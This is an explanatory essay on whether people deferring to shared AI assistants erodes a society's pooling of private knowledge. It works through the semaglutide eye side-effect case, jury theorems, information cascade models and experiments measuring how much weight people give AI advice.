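# Can a society that defers to AI assistants still aggregate its private knowledge?

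## What it takes to pool what people privately know

Information aggregation is the process of combining what many people separately know into a shared belief. Elections, market prices, scientific journals and systems for reporting drug side effects all do some of this, and mathematicians, economists and political theorists have asked since the eighteenth century when such arrangements arrive at the truth. AI assistants now affect the process because many people get answers from the same few systems, and developers train later systems on text those people write. Whether this helps or harms a society's shared knowledge depends on what happens to the evidence each person had before asking.

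The discovery of a drug side effect shows how the older process works. In the late summer of 2023, doctors at Mass Eye and Ear, a Boston eye hospital, diagnosed three patients in one week with NAION, an uncommon condition in which poor blood flow to the optic nerve permanently damages the sight of one eye (Mass Eye and Ear, 2024). All three were taking semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. According to Mass General Brigham's *How does semaglutide work for weight loss and diabetes treatment?*, the doctors noticed the link in conversation, when the neuro-ophthalmologist Joseph Rizzo mentioned one case at a morning review, which he thought was an anecdote, and a resident who had come up from the emergency room had just seen another. Mass General Brigham also reports that Rizzo's team then went through the records of 17,000 patients, and that their study covered more than 600 people with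 NAION over six years.

The Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* counts 28 Danish reports by the end of May 2025. The agency pressed for a European review after two Danish registry studies appeared. In June 2025 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide (EMA, *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect*, 2025). It affects up to 1 in 10,000 users, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Eye disorder is a 'very rare' side effect of weight-loss drugs*. At that rate, a doctor with 200 patients on semaglutide would expect 0.02 cases, and fifty such doctors together would expect one.

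Suppose each of these doctors had asked the same AI assistant about the suspected link in 2023. An assistant that relied on the published literature would have correctly answered that no study had established one, and each doctor might have dropped the suspicion. This scenario is now plausible. The Miami Herald reported that more than half of US physicians regularly use the same medical chatbot, OpenEvidence, and that they brought it 30 million questions and consultations in one month of 2026.

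### Private signals, log-odds and deference

A private signal is a piece of evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly, such as the resident's patient. Its accuracy, written q, is the chance that it points to the truth. Aggregation is efficient when each independent signal counts once, at its proper weight. If people are estimating a quantity and their signals are equally good, the efficient answer is the plain average of the signals. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this average as the benchmark for judging what an AI adds or takes away.

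For yes-or-no questions, the convenient scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A signal with q = 0.6 moves the log-odds up or down by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Starting from even odds, two agreeing signals give 0.81, which is a probability of 69 percent, and three give 77 percent. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an AI's answer on the same scale. If the AI's accuracy, a, is 0.9, its answer moves the log-odds by 2.20, more than five agreeing private signals would but less than six.

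Suppose the evidence from a doctor's own patient suggests that the drug is to blame, but the assistant says it is not. Her log-odds are 0.41 minus 2.20, or −1.79, which is a 14 percent chance that the drug is to blame. If her patient's evidence had pointed the other way, the chance would be 7 percent. Her best yes-or-no answer is "no" in both cases. This is deference, meaning that she gives the AI's answer so much weight that her own signal no longer changes what she says or does. Deferring may be sensible for her, but anyone who later reads her "no" can't tell what she saw in her patient, because she would have written it either way. A run of such decisions is called an information cascade. If she had written "14 percent" instead, a reader who knew the assistant's answer could have worked out which way her patient's evidence pointed.

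### Why many weak signals beat one good one

The oldest mathematical case for pooling is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if every member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a big group settles near each member's chance of being right, which is above one half.

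With q = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time in a group of three, 75.3 percent in a group of eleven, and 97.9 percent in a group of 101. The last figure is the chance of 51 or more correct votes, which is the sum of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) for k from 51 to 101.

Copying quickly undoes this. The encyclopedia describes a model in which voters each copy an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise vote on their own evidence. The table shows the model's results, first for a leader who is no better informed than anyone else and then for an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time. The last row assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the voters' errors.

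| How 101 people reach their answers | One person is right | The group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses only their own signal | 60% | 98% |
| Each copies the leader with probability 0.1 | 60% | 90% |
| Each copies the leader with probability 0.2 | 60% | 72% |
| Each copies the leader with probability 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| All repeat the assistant | 90% | 90% |
| The group pools all private signals and counts the assistant's answer once | 90% | 99% |

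When half of the votes are copies of the leader's, adding a hundred people makes the group barely more accurate than the leader alone. Testing individuals would not reveal this, because nobody in the copying rows is a worse judge than before.

Members of real groups judge less independently than Condorcet assumed. Doctors share textbooks, training and published evidence, so their errors are correlated even if they never speak to one another. The 98 percent is therefore a ceiling for this group size and this q, and few professions would come near it.

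### Knowledge that reasoning cannot supply

If an AI reasons better than any doctor, whether it matters that doctors stop contributing depends on the kind of knowledge at stake. The classic statement of this point is Hayek's argument about economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that if one mind held all the relevant facts, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". He thought no mind could hold them, because they are scattered among individuals and are incomplete and often contradictory. A shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" and distinguished it from scientific knowledge of general rules, which he was willing to leave to well-chosen experts.

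A theorem belongs on the logical side because anyone with the axioms and enough reasoning power can derive it. People who accept an AI's proof therefore withhold no evidence that the AI lacked. But no amount of reasoning from the 2023 pharmacology literature would have revealed that a particular patient in Boston had just lost sight in one eye. Somebody had to see the patient, ask about medicines and tell others what they had learned.

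A version of this distinction appears in the jury theorems. Doctors who each run a separate test on a patient add information, while doctors who all study the same scan add only interpretations of it, so even a large majority of them can do no better than the scan allows. An assistant may well be the best interpreter of the scan, but it cannot supply the information that separate tests would have provided.

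Hayek thought that prices did much of the pooling. When a source of tin fails, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without learning why. No market quotes a price for the suspicion that a drug harms the optic nerve. Medicine relies instead on a public record of visible decisions, judgments and texts, and pooling through such a record needs four things:

1. Acquisition: people obtain signals of their own.
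2. Expression: those signals affect what people say or do.
3. Fair counting: the record counts each independent signal once, at its proper weight.
4. Reach: the record gets to those who decide.

The semaglutide case met all four conditions, partly by luck. Human reporting often does not. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review in which doctors and other staff failed to report as many as 94 percent of adverse drug reactions. In Canada, only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. These are failures of expression, since somebody had treated the patients and could have reported the reactions. Under-reporting also makes fair counting harder. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that it may differ between drugs and between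 serious and mild reactions, so an analyst cannot correct for it by multiplying the reports by a constant.

### The loop from question to training data

An AI assistant becomes part of this process through a loop in which people ask it questions, it answers, people act and write, and developers train later models on what they wrote.

*People ask.* This link affects how people acquire knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis. The effort yields a private signal about the patient and a thin public signal that adds to medical knowledge. If a quick answer makes the effort unnecessary, the public signal is lost too. But an assistant could also help doctors learn more. A good one might tell the doctor to ask which drugs the patient takes, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that doctors could spend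 the time they save on harder problems that generate more public knowledge.

The assistant's answer can affect whether people express what they privately know, because everyone who asks receives much the same evidence at the same moment. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that the most common use of AI among physicians was summarising research and standards of care, which nearly four in ten already did. When a doctor asks about a suspected link, an answer of "no known link" encourages the doctor to defer. An answer that distinguishes "nobody has studied this" from "studies found nothing", and says where to report a suspected case, would make the doctor's own observation more likely to enter the record.

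Once people act and write, it becomes difficult to count their evidence fairly. Lu and colleagues observe that agreement in a crowd may come from independent evidence or from repeated reliance on one AI prediction, and the visible record looks the same either way. If five people repeat one signal that is right 60 percent of the time, a reader who takes them for five independent witnesses will be 88 percent confident when 60 percent is right. Such double counting could plausibly happen in medical charts. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5 percent of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical workflows by 2024. It describes a patient with a subtle collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly state that there are no acute findings. Each report stays in the chart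 and looks like a fresh reading.

*Developers train on the text.* The make-up of the training data determines how much each person's evidence counts, and the weighting can be unfair even if nobody intends a bias. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found that long, complex patient records produced the most repeated material in one AI-generated collection of clinical text, so patients with brief notes counted for less. The study looked for resulting harm on rare conditions but could not demonstrate any. Removing duplicates and recording where text came from would improve the weighting. Developers' use of published text may also greatly widen the reach of medical journals. OpenEvidence draws on the full text of the JAMA journals under an agreement described in the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, so a finding published there can inform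 answers to doctors who would never have opened the issue. This kind of retrieval lets assistants use published findings without being retrained.

### Better decisions with worse pooling

In the table above, when 101 people stop using their own signals and all repeat the assistant's answer, each person's error rate falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, but the group's rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. Each person is right to switch, and a study that measured only individual accuracy would show an improvement.

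In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the same divergence over time. General knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a community, accumulates from people's efforts to solve their own problems. Accurate advice about those problems improves today's decisions but gives people less reason to make the effort, and no individual takes into account what the rest of the community loses. A second result, which receives less attention, is that better pooling of the general knowledge people do produce always raises welfare. An AI that only gives advice and an AI that also gathers evidence can therefore have opposite effects.

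There are good reasons to think AI could gather evidence better than people have. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply to Hayek that machine learning can turn much local and tacit knowledge into data that others can copy and combine. Their example is Walmart, whose analysts can learn from sales records what once only the shopkeeper knew. If an assistant's answer were the efficient combination of all 101 private signals, it would be right 98 percent of the time, and deferring to it would do no harm on that question. But the retail analogy is imperfect, because a till records every sale automatically, while a side effect enters the data only if a clinician suspects one and writes it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation can reduce people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

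Still, the human alternative in Boston depended on a resident happening to walk into the right meeting. A company that receives millions of clinical questions a month could in principle notice three doctors asking about the same rare condition and the same drug within a week. But it would have to look for such clusters and report them, and the doctors would have to mention the drug in their questions.

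## Information cascades when everyone sees the same AI answer

A doctor who suspects a side effect can often tell from her colleagues' prescriptions, notes and published cases what they have decided. She can learn from those decisions only to the extent that they reflect what each colleague saw. Two papers showed independently in 1992 that sensible people who watch one another's decisions may stop using their own evidence after only a few have acted.

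*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them one after another. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has one private signal about which is better. The signals are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B. But the one person whose signal favours A chooses first, and she goes to A. The second person infers her signal, which cancels his own, so he relies on the 51 percent and chooses A too. The third learns nothing from his choice, because he would have chosen A with either signal, so she faces the same decision he did. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her, and all hundred people end up at A, although their pooled signals would make it almost certain that B is better.

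### How two agreements silence everyone else

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) found that people soon ignore their own signals even without the head start. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey, works through the model with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each has a private signal with q = 0.7, worth 0.85 in log-odds, and the question starts at even odds.

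Ann has only her signal to go on, so her answer reveals it. Bob combines her signal with his own. If the two agree, he gives the same answer as Ann. If they disagree, they cancel out, and under the survey's assumption he follows his own. Either way, his answer reveals his signal too.

If Ann and Bob both answered "yes", the log-odds are 1.69 before Carol considers her own signal. A contrary signal lowers them to 0.85, which still favours "yes", so she answers "yes" whatever her signal. Dan, who comes next, knows this and learns nothing from her answer. He is therefore in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagreed, their answers cancel out and Carol starts from the same position as Ann.

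With q = 0.7, Ann and Bob are both right 49 percent of the time, both wrong 9 percent of the time, and split 42 percent of the time. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.42 to the fifth power, about 1 percent. A cascade is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 percent, and wrong the other 15.5 percent of the time, however many people join it. If 101 people with the same signals voted simultaneously, the majority would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

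Carol's choice is the best one for her, but the people after her lose the benefit of knowing her signal. Banerjee called this the herd externality, and showed that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

### Cascades, conformity and justified agreement

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted cascades with other sources of uniform behaviour, such as punishment of deviants, a taste for conformity (which nobody in this model has), and conventions like driving on one side of the road. Those usually become firmer as more people join, but a cascade does not, because the thousandth follower adds no evidence to what Ann and Bob supplied.

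This makes cascades fragile. A public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can make people consult their own evidence again. The 1992 paper calculated the effect of such signals in a sequence of 1,000 people with q = 0.75, who toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. Without public signals, the sequence ends in the right cascade 81 percent of the time. With one public signal on average, the figure is 86 percent, and with ten it is 98 percent.

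Justified agreement can look the same as a cascade from outside. If everyone could see everyone else's signals, people would also converge on one answer, and it would nearly always be right. The difference is that in a cascade, a person would have given the same answer even if her own signal had been different. The survey therefore distinguishes a cascade from a herd, which is any situation where everyone acts alike from some point on. People in a herd may still be using their own evidence and happen to agree, but an observer can't tell this from their answers alone.

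### An answer that arrives before anyone decides

In the 1992 paper's model, if the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person copies her and so do all the rest. If it is slightly less accurate, the second person uses his own signal, and everyone from the third onwards is better off. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of the most senior. An AI answer that everyone sees before deciding has the opposite effect, as if the most senior judge always voted first.

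Lu and colleagues formalise this case. Each person has a private signal and sees both the earlier answers and the same AI answer as everyone else. The AI's answer moves the starting log-odds from zero to plus or minus ln(a/(1−a)) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The outcome then depends on whether a is at least q.

If a is at least q, the AI's answer weighs at least as much as the first person's private signal, so she defers to it (assuming people settle ties in the AI's favour when a equals q). Others learn nothing about her signal from her answer, so each later person is in the same position and also defers. The cascade therefore starts with the first person, and no private signal ever enters the public record.

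The threshold shifts if people already lean one way. If q = 0.7 and everyone starts out 62 percent confident in one answer, an AI that supports that answer can start a cascade with only 59 percent accuracy, while one that opposes it needs 79 percent. An assistant's "no known link" would therefore start a cascade more easily among doctors who already thought the drug was safe.

If a is below q, private signals still affect people's answers at first. With a = 0.6 and an AI answer of "yes", the log-odds begin at 0.41. If the first person's signal is also "yes", the total is 1.25 and her answer starts a cascade. If her signal is "no", the total is −0.44 and she answers "no". A second "no" signal from the next person then starts a cascade against the AI's answer, while a "yes" signal returns the log-odds to 0.41. From the starting position, it therefore takes two "no" signals in a row to start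 a cascade against the AI's answer, but only one "yes" signal to start a cascade in its favor.

If the AI is right, the first person agrees with it 70 percent of the time. She disagrees and the second person restores the starting position 21 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). The chance P of ending on the truth satisfies P = 0.7 + 0.21P, so P = 0.7/0.79, or 0.886. If the AI is wrong, two people in a row must have correct signals to overturn its answer, which gives P = 0.49 + 0.21P, so P = 0.620. Both figures hold for any AI accuracy a between 0.5 and 0.7, because in that range a affects only how often the process starts on the right side. Once a reaches 0.7, they become 1 and 0, because the crowd keeps the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong.

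The next table applies these formulas to a large crowd with q = 0.7. In the middle column, people treat the AI's answer as weaker evidence than one private signal, even where it is stronger.

| The AI's true accuracy | Crowd that gives the AI little weight | Crowd that defers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 75% | 82% | 75% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

A crowd that defers to the AI does better than one that keeps using its own private signals once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5 percent. This is also the probability that two agreeing private signals are right. The figures match because a crowd using its own signals collects very few of them before a cascade starts, so an AI more accurate than two agreeing signals outperforms it.

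Which column applies depends on how accurate people believe the AI is. (In the experimental data that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, the average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression.) People who correctly believe that an AI is right 75 percent of the time will defer to it, because they would be right only 70 percent of the time alone. If they had underrated the AI, the crowd would have reached 82 percent. Overrating an AI does more damage than underrating it, because a crowd that defers to an AI with 55 percent accuracy does worse than it would with no AI, while underrating an excellent AI only keeps the crowd from getting above 88.6 percent.

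### Why the remaining errors are harder to correct

A crowd that knows how accurate its AI is answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the AI is 69 percent accurate, it gets 310 of them wrong. The crowd corrects about 192 of these errors but also overturns 79 right answers, so it ends up wrong on 197 questions. If the AI is 71 percent accurate, it makes 290 errors and the crowd corrects none of them. The slightly better AI therefore lowers the crowd's accuracy from 80 percent to 71 percent. An AI with 90 percent accuracy makes only 100 errors, well below 197, but the crowd still corrects none of them.

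People cannot tell when the AI is wrong, so they give its wrong answers as much weight as its right ones. That weight grows as the AI's record improves. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, private signals against its answer must outnumber those for it by three to outweigh it. The required margin rises to six at 99 percent accuracy and nine at 99.9 percent. A crowd could easily reach a margin of nine if its members saw one another's evidence, but in a crowd that defers, each person has only her own signal to weigh against the AI's answer.

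Average accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of such a system. Lu and colleagues propose reporting separately how often the crowd keeps the AI's right answers and how often it corrects the wrong ones, and they allow the two failures to be weighted differently. If accepting a falsehood is five times as bad as discarding a truth, then by their formula a crowd should defer once the AI's accuracy reaches 96 percent. That ratio seems reasonable for drug safety, where wrongly accepting "no link" can leave patients exposed for years.

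### What a hundred agreeing judgments are worth

Suppose a regulator finds 100 doctors' answers on file, all in agreement, and each doctor's own signal has q = 0.7. If she treats the answers as independent judgments, she gets log-odds of 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7, or odds of about 6 × 10³⁶ to 1. If all the doctors had first seen the same AI answer, with a = 0.85, the file contains only that answer's evidence, which gives log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, or odds of less than 6 to 1.

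A second hundred doctors would add another 84.7 to the regulator's total without adding any evidence. Lu and colleagues prove that this overestimate grows in proportion to the number of people, whether the AI is above or below the threshold. It would grow at the same rate without any AI, because the followers in an ordinary cascade add no evidence either.

A regulator who knew about cascades would do better, because she would count the hundred answers as only about two signals and put the probability at 84.5 percent. But if the doctors had deferred to an AI with 71 percent accuracy, the right figure would be 71 percent. To interpret the file correctly, she has to know that the doctors saw an AI's answer and how reliable that AI is on this sort of question.

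### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Much of the loss in the model comes from restricting people to "yes" or "no", since a stated probability would reveal the signal behind it. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, a continuous range of answers generally lets people reach the truth, provided that any small change in belief changes the answer. A ceiling can violate this condition. If nobody may state a probability above 75 percent, everyone with a stronger belief gives the same answer. Extra options can also hurt, because people may settle early on an attractive compromise. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) extends the model to people who rank several options. It finds that the order of any pair can lock in once it leads by two, but argues that the top of the ranking can still come out right. Many medical decisions remain binary whatever the doctor believes, since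 she either prescribes the drug or does not.

Lu and colleagues also consider an AI that gives a graded score instead of a binary answer. A private signal with q = 0.7 can still outweigh a score equivalent to 60 percent, but a score equivalent to 95 percent starts a cascade immediately. So if an AI is accurate on average but expresses real doubt about hard cases, people could still act on their own evidence in those cases.

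A more fundamental assumption is that no private signal is ever very strong. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) is the standard reference on what happens without it. A wrong herd can last forever only if signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how strong any one of them can be. If signals are unbounded, there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to outweigh the public record, however one-sided it has become. A doctor might have such evidence if a patient's rash cleared every time he stopped taking a drug and returned every time he resumed it. To overrule an AI with 99 percent accuracy, though, she would need a signal that was more than 99 percent reliable.

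The wait for such a person can be very long. In an earlier version of the paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved that the average time before a correct herd starts is infinite when such a herd is inevitable and no signal is conclusive. The survey adds that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, very strong signals from one with none. Eventual correction is little help when the mistake concerns a drug already on the market.

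Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail even when people continue to act on their private evidence. When people have different preferences, beliefs can settle at a point where no one can draw a decisive lesson from past choices. For example, if some patients refuse a drug because they fear a side effect and others because they dislike injections, a count of refusals may reveal little about the side effect.

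*Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) shows that more informative private signals can leave some people worse off when they learn from one another's actions, because those actions may then convey less. With two possible signals and two choices, better signals never make anyone worse off, apart from exact ties. Near the AI threshold, the gains can be large. If the AI's accuracy is 75 percent and people's own rises from 70 to 76 percent, they stop deferring at once, and the crowd's accuracy, by the formulas above, is 87 percent instead of 75.

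Visible reasons change the result more than any of this, because they reveal people's signals directly. Suppose 25 people with q = 0.7 each publish what they saw, alongside the answer of an AI with 90 percent accuracy. A reader who counts every signal once and the AI once will overturn 96 percent of the AI's wrong answers and fewer than 1 percent of its right ones. This works only if the reasons are people's own, because 25 doctors who paste in the AI's explanation add no information to the AI's answer.

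Finally, the calculations assume that the AI's errors are independent of people's. This is doubtful, since both often learn from the same literature. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who ignores the overlap and so counts the shared evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) separates this mistake from a general tendency to trust or distrust the AI, and gives the weights that a person should use if she understands the overlap. If she and the AI are equally accurate, and she already has half of the cues behind its answer, she should count each of their views at two thirds of face value. If the AI has all of her cues and more, deferring to it loses no information.

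The damaging case is the intermediate one, where people have some evidence of their own but tend to go wrong on the same questions as the AI. If their accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent on the questions that a weak AI gets wrong, they would correct 47 percent of its errors instead of 62 percent. In Lu and colleagues' data, whole groups of participants went against the AI on some news stories whether or not it was right, which suggests that the participants' impressions, and therefore some of their errors, were correlated.

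### When people suspect an echo

In the cases so far, everyone sees the AI's answer and knows that the others have seen it. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, studies a population where only some people use the AI and nobody can tell who they are. The users all receive the same AI answer, and everyone else has a fresh private signal. Wang identifies two opposing effects. Repeated use of one answer makes runs of identical decisions more likely (echo-herding). But people who know that a run may echo one AI answer treat it as weaker evidence and rely more on their own signals (the echo-discount).

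Discounting agreement that may come from a shared AI often fails to prevent a cascade. Suppose that half of the population uses an AI with 70 percent accuracy and the other half relies on private signals that are equally accurate. There is a one in four chance that the first two people both used the AI, so if they agree, their answer is 79 percent likely to be correct, compared with 84.5 percent if their signals were independent. A third person whose own signal points the other way will still follow them, because her signal is only 70 percent accurate.

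When the AI is less accurate than private signals, its effect depends on what people do when the evidence is exactly balanced. If they follow their own signals, 15.5 percent of cascades are wrong without an AI at q = 0.7, and any use of a weak AI raises that figure. If they toss a coin, 24.7 percent are wrong without an AI, and a small proportion of AI users lowers that figure. This is because the first decision becomes slightly less reliable than a private signal, so a second person whose signal disagrees with it follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. Once more than half the population uses the weak AI, wrong cascades are more common than without it under either rule.

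When an AI is between 70 and 84.5 percent accurate, improving it can make a wrong cascade more likely. Wang calculated the chance of a wrong cascade when one person in ten uses the AI. That chance generally falls as the AI improves, but it jumps twice, by about 3 and 4 percentage points. After each jump, the AI's accuracy has to rise by another 4 or 5 points to bring the chance back to its earlier level.

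Above 84.5 percent, the discount does not change where the crowd ends up. An AI user whose answer contradicts even a long run of identical decisions will depart from the run. Nobody else would, so the departure reveals the AI's answer to everyone, and the crowd follows it. The chance of a wrong cascade therefore equals the AI's error rate, whether one person in ten uses the AI or nine in ten. The number of users affects only how soon the AI's answer is revealed.

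## How much weight people give to AI advice

Whether a crowd defers depends on how accurate its members believe the AI is, so the models require data on how people weigh AI advice in practice. The key measure is the ratio of the weight a person gives the AI's answer to the weight she gives her own signal. On a yes-or-no question, she defers once this ratio reaches 1. If she knows both accuracies, this happens when the AI's accuracy, a, reaches her signal's accuracy, q.

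When people estimate a number, researchers usually measure the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them. If a doctor first puts a risk at 20 percent, the AI's estimate is 60 and she moves to 30, the weight of advice is 0.25. The ratio of that weight to the weight on her own estimate is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Even when this ratio is above 1, her final number still depends on her first estimate.

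Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised 2026), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students who used ChatGPT on more days of the week gave its advice no more weight, but students who believed that AI would do better than humans at the task gave it more. Stated trust is therefore some guide to the weight people give AI advice, though it does not supply the ratio. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also found stated trust broadly consistent with how often people followed advice.

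People may also give heavy weight to an adviser they seldom consult. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game in which players had to type a code within seconds to see one AI's advice. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 percent with a ten-character code. Of 69 players, 20 never obtained it and three did so every time. (The codes grew longer as the game went on, so fatigue may explain part of the fall.)

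### Eleven people and a news story

Lu and colleagues made the most direct estimate of the ratio by fitting their cascade model to data from an earlier experiment. In 480 sequences of 11 people, participants judged whether a news story was real or fake. Each person made a first judgment, saw the final judgments of those before her, and then made her own final judgment. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw an AI's verdict before their first judgment, and in the rest they saw it after. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, while unaided people in a pilot study were right about 51.5 percent of the time.

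Measured in log-odds, the AI's verdict carried evidence of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and a person's own impression only 0.06. Perfectly calibrated participants would therefore have given the AI's verdict about 18 times the weight of their own impression. All eleven would have repeated the verdict, and the record would have contained none of their impressions.

The average person gave the AI 0.49 times as much weight as their own impression (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). They gave one earlier participant's judgment about 0.14 times as much weight as their own impression, so the AI counted for about 3.5 times as much as one participant. If people applied these weights exactly, someone who disagreed with the AI would switch to its answer only once the earlier participants who sided with it outnumbered those against it by four. Because people under-relied on the AI, their judgments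 still revealed their private signals.

On these stories, however, the signals carried very little information. A majority of eleven independent impressions, each right 51.5 percent of the time, is right 54 percent of the time, and matching the AI would take about 500. The same discount would preserve far more useful evidence among doctors with q = 0.7, since a majority of three independent signals of that quality is right 78 percent of the time.

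The figure of 18 is sensitive to small changes in people's measured accuracy because that accuracy was so close to chance. If people had been right 55 percent of the time, the figure would have been 5.5. In either case, calibrated users would all have followed the AI. The 0.49 does not depend on the measured accuracies, but it comes from one set of 40 stories and from participants who took part in several groups.

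In groups where the AI's verdict came first, it carried 6.1 times as much weight as one earlier participant's judgment. Lu and colleagues could not compare that weight with the weight of people's own impressions in these groups, because the first judgment might already have reflected the AI's verdict.

A minority of participants also deferred to the AI much more than average. The model classified about 20 percent as giving the AI at least as much weight as their own impression and 46 percent as clearly favouring their own impression. It could not classify the rest. Even a minority who defer too much can make a crowd much worse at correcting the AI's errors. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd with q = 0.7 in which 40 percent of people overweighted an AI with 85 percent accuracy and the others underweighted it. The crowd corrected only 19 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 62 percent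 when everyone keeps using their own signals.

### ChatGPT, classmates and linguists

Participants in the news experiment had good reason to prefer the AI to one another, but Fu and Hanaki compared advisers of almost equal quality. They asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to estimate what percentage of each of 30 news articles a human had written. Some articles were written entirely by humans, some by GPT-2, an early language model, and some by both. Each student made an estimate, saw advice for ten seconds and then made a second estimate. For 45 students the advice came from GPT-4, and for the other 42 it was another student's first estimate.

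On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, advice from GPT-4 scored 0.721 on average and advice from students scored 0.719. Always answering "50 percent" would have scored 0.603. Yet students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice only 0.326. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, each should get half the weight, so the students gave too little weight to their peers' advice and, if anything, slightly too much to ChatGPT's.

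Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025. These students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505 and advice from academic linguists a weight of 0.551. The linguists' estimates scored only 0.692, perhaps because they had not been paid for accuracy, but the students could not see the scores and seem to have relied on reputation. The students used ChatGPT much more in daily life than those in the earlier sessions, yet gave its advice less weight. Fu and Hanaki suspect that opinions of AI detectors had changed between the sessions. They had also moved a questionnaire to an earlier point in the session, which makes the results harder to compare between years.

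In the first Osaka sessions, participants gave ChatGPT about three times as much weight as a fellow student, relative to their own view. This is close to the ratio of 3.5 in the news experiment. But the two experiments differ in how much weight participants gave the AI compared with their own view, which determines whether they defer.

### Two AI advisers at once

Many people now have both an AI system at work and a personal AI assistant. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, 69 players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Each player made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers scripted all the advice but labeled it as coming from a city decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI or a human expert.

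When both AIs gave advice, players' final forecasts were best described by weights of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. These nearly equal weights are sensible if the three forecasts are equally good and their errors are independent. If the two AIs had been one model under two names, they should have received half the weight between them, but players would have given them 0.65.

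When players had only the enterprise AI, they had also given themselves a weight of 0.35. The weight they gave the second AI therefore seems to have come mainly from the first AI's share and not from their own, although the estimates are imprecise and the tasks differed between rounds.

The next table puts the experiments on one scale, where a person's own first answer has a weight of 1. The ranges for Liu and Sinchaisri come from two ways of averaging the same data, one of which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast.

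| Experiment | Adviser | Weight relative to own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, news stories | AI verdict | 0.5 |
| | One earlier participant | 0.1 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 | ChatGPT | 1.5 |
| | Another student | 0.5 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | ChatGPT | 1.0 |
| | Linguist | 1.2 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, one adviser | Enterprise AI | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| | Personal AI | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| | Human expert | 0.8 to 1.2 |

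These ratios lie on both sides of 1, so we can't say in general whether people trust an AI more than themselves. But people often follow AI advice partially, and that is enough to spread one model's peculiarities. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, found that two general-purpose models gave materially different advice when given identical information. A substantial part of that difference carried over into people's portfolios, even when they followed neither model fully.

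### Answers from people who would have had none

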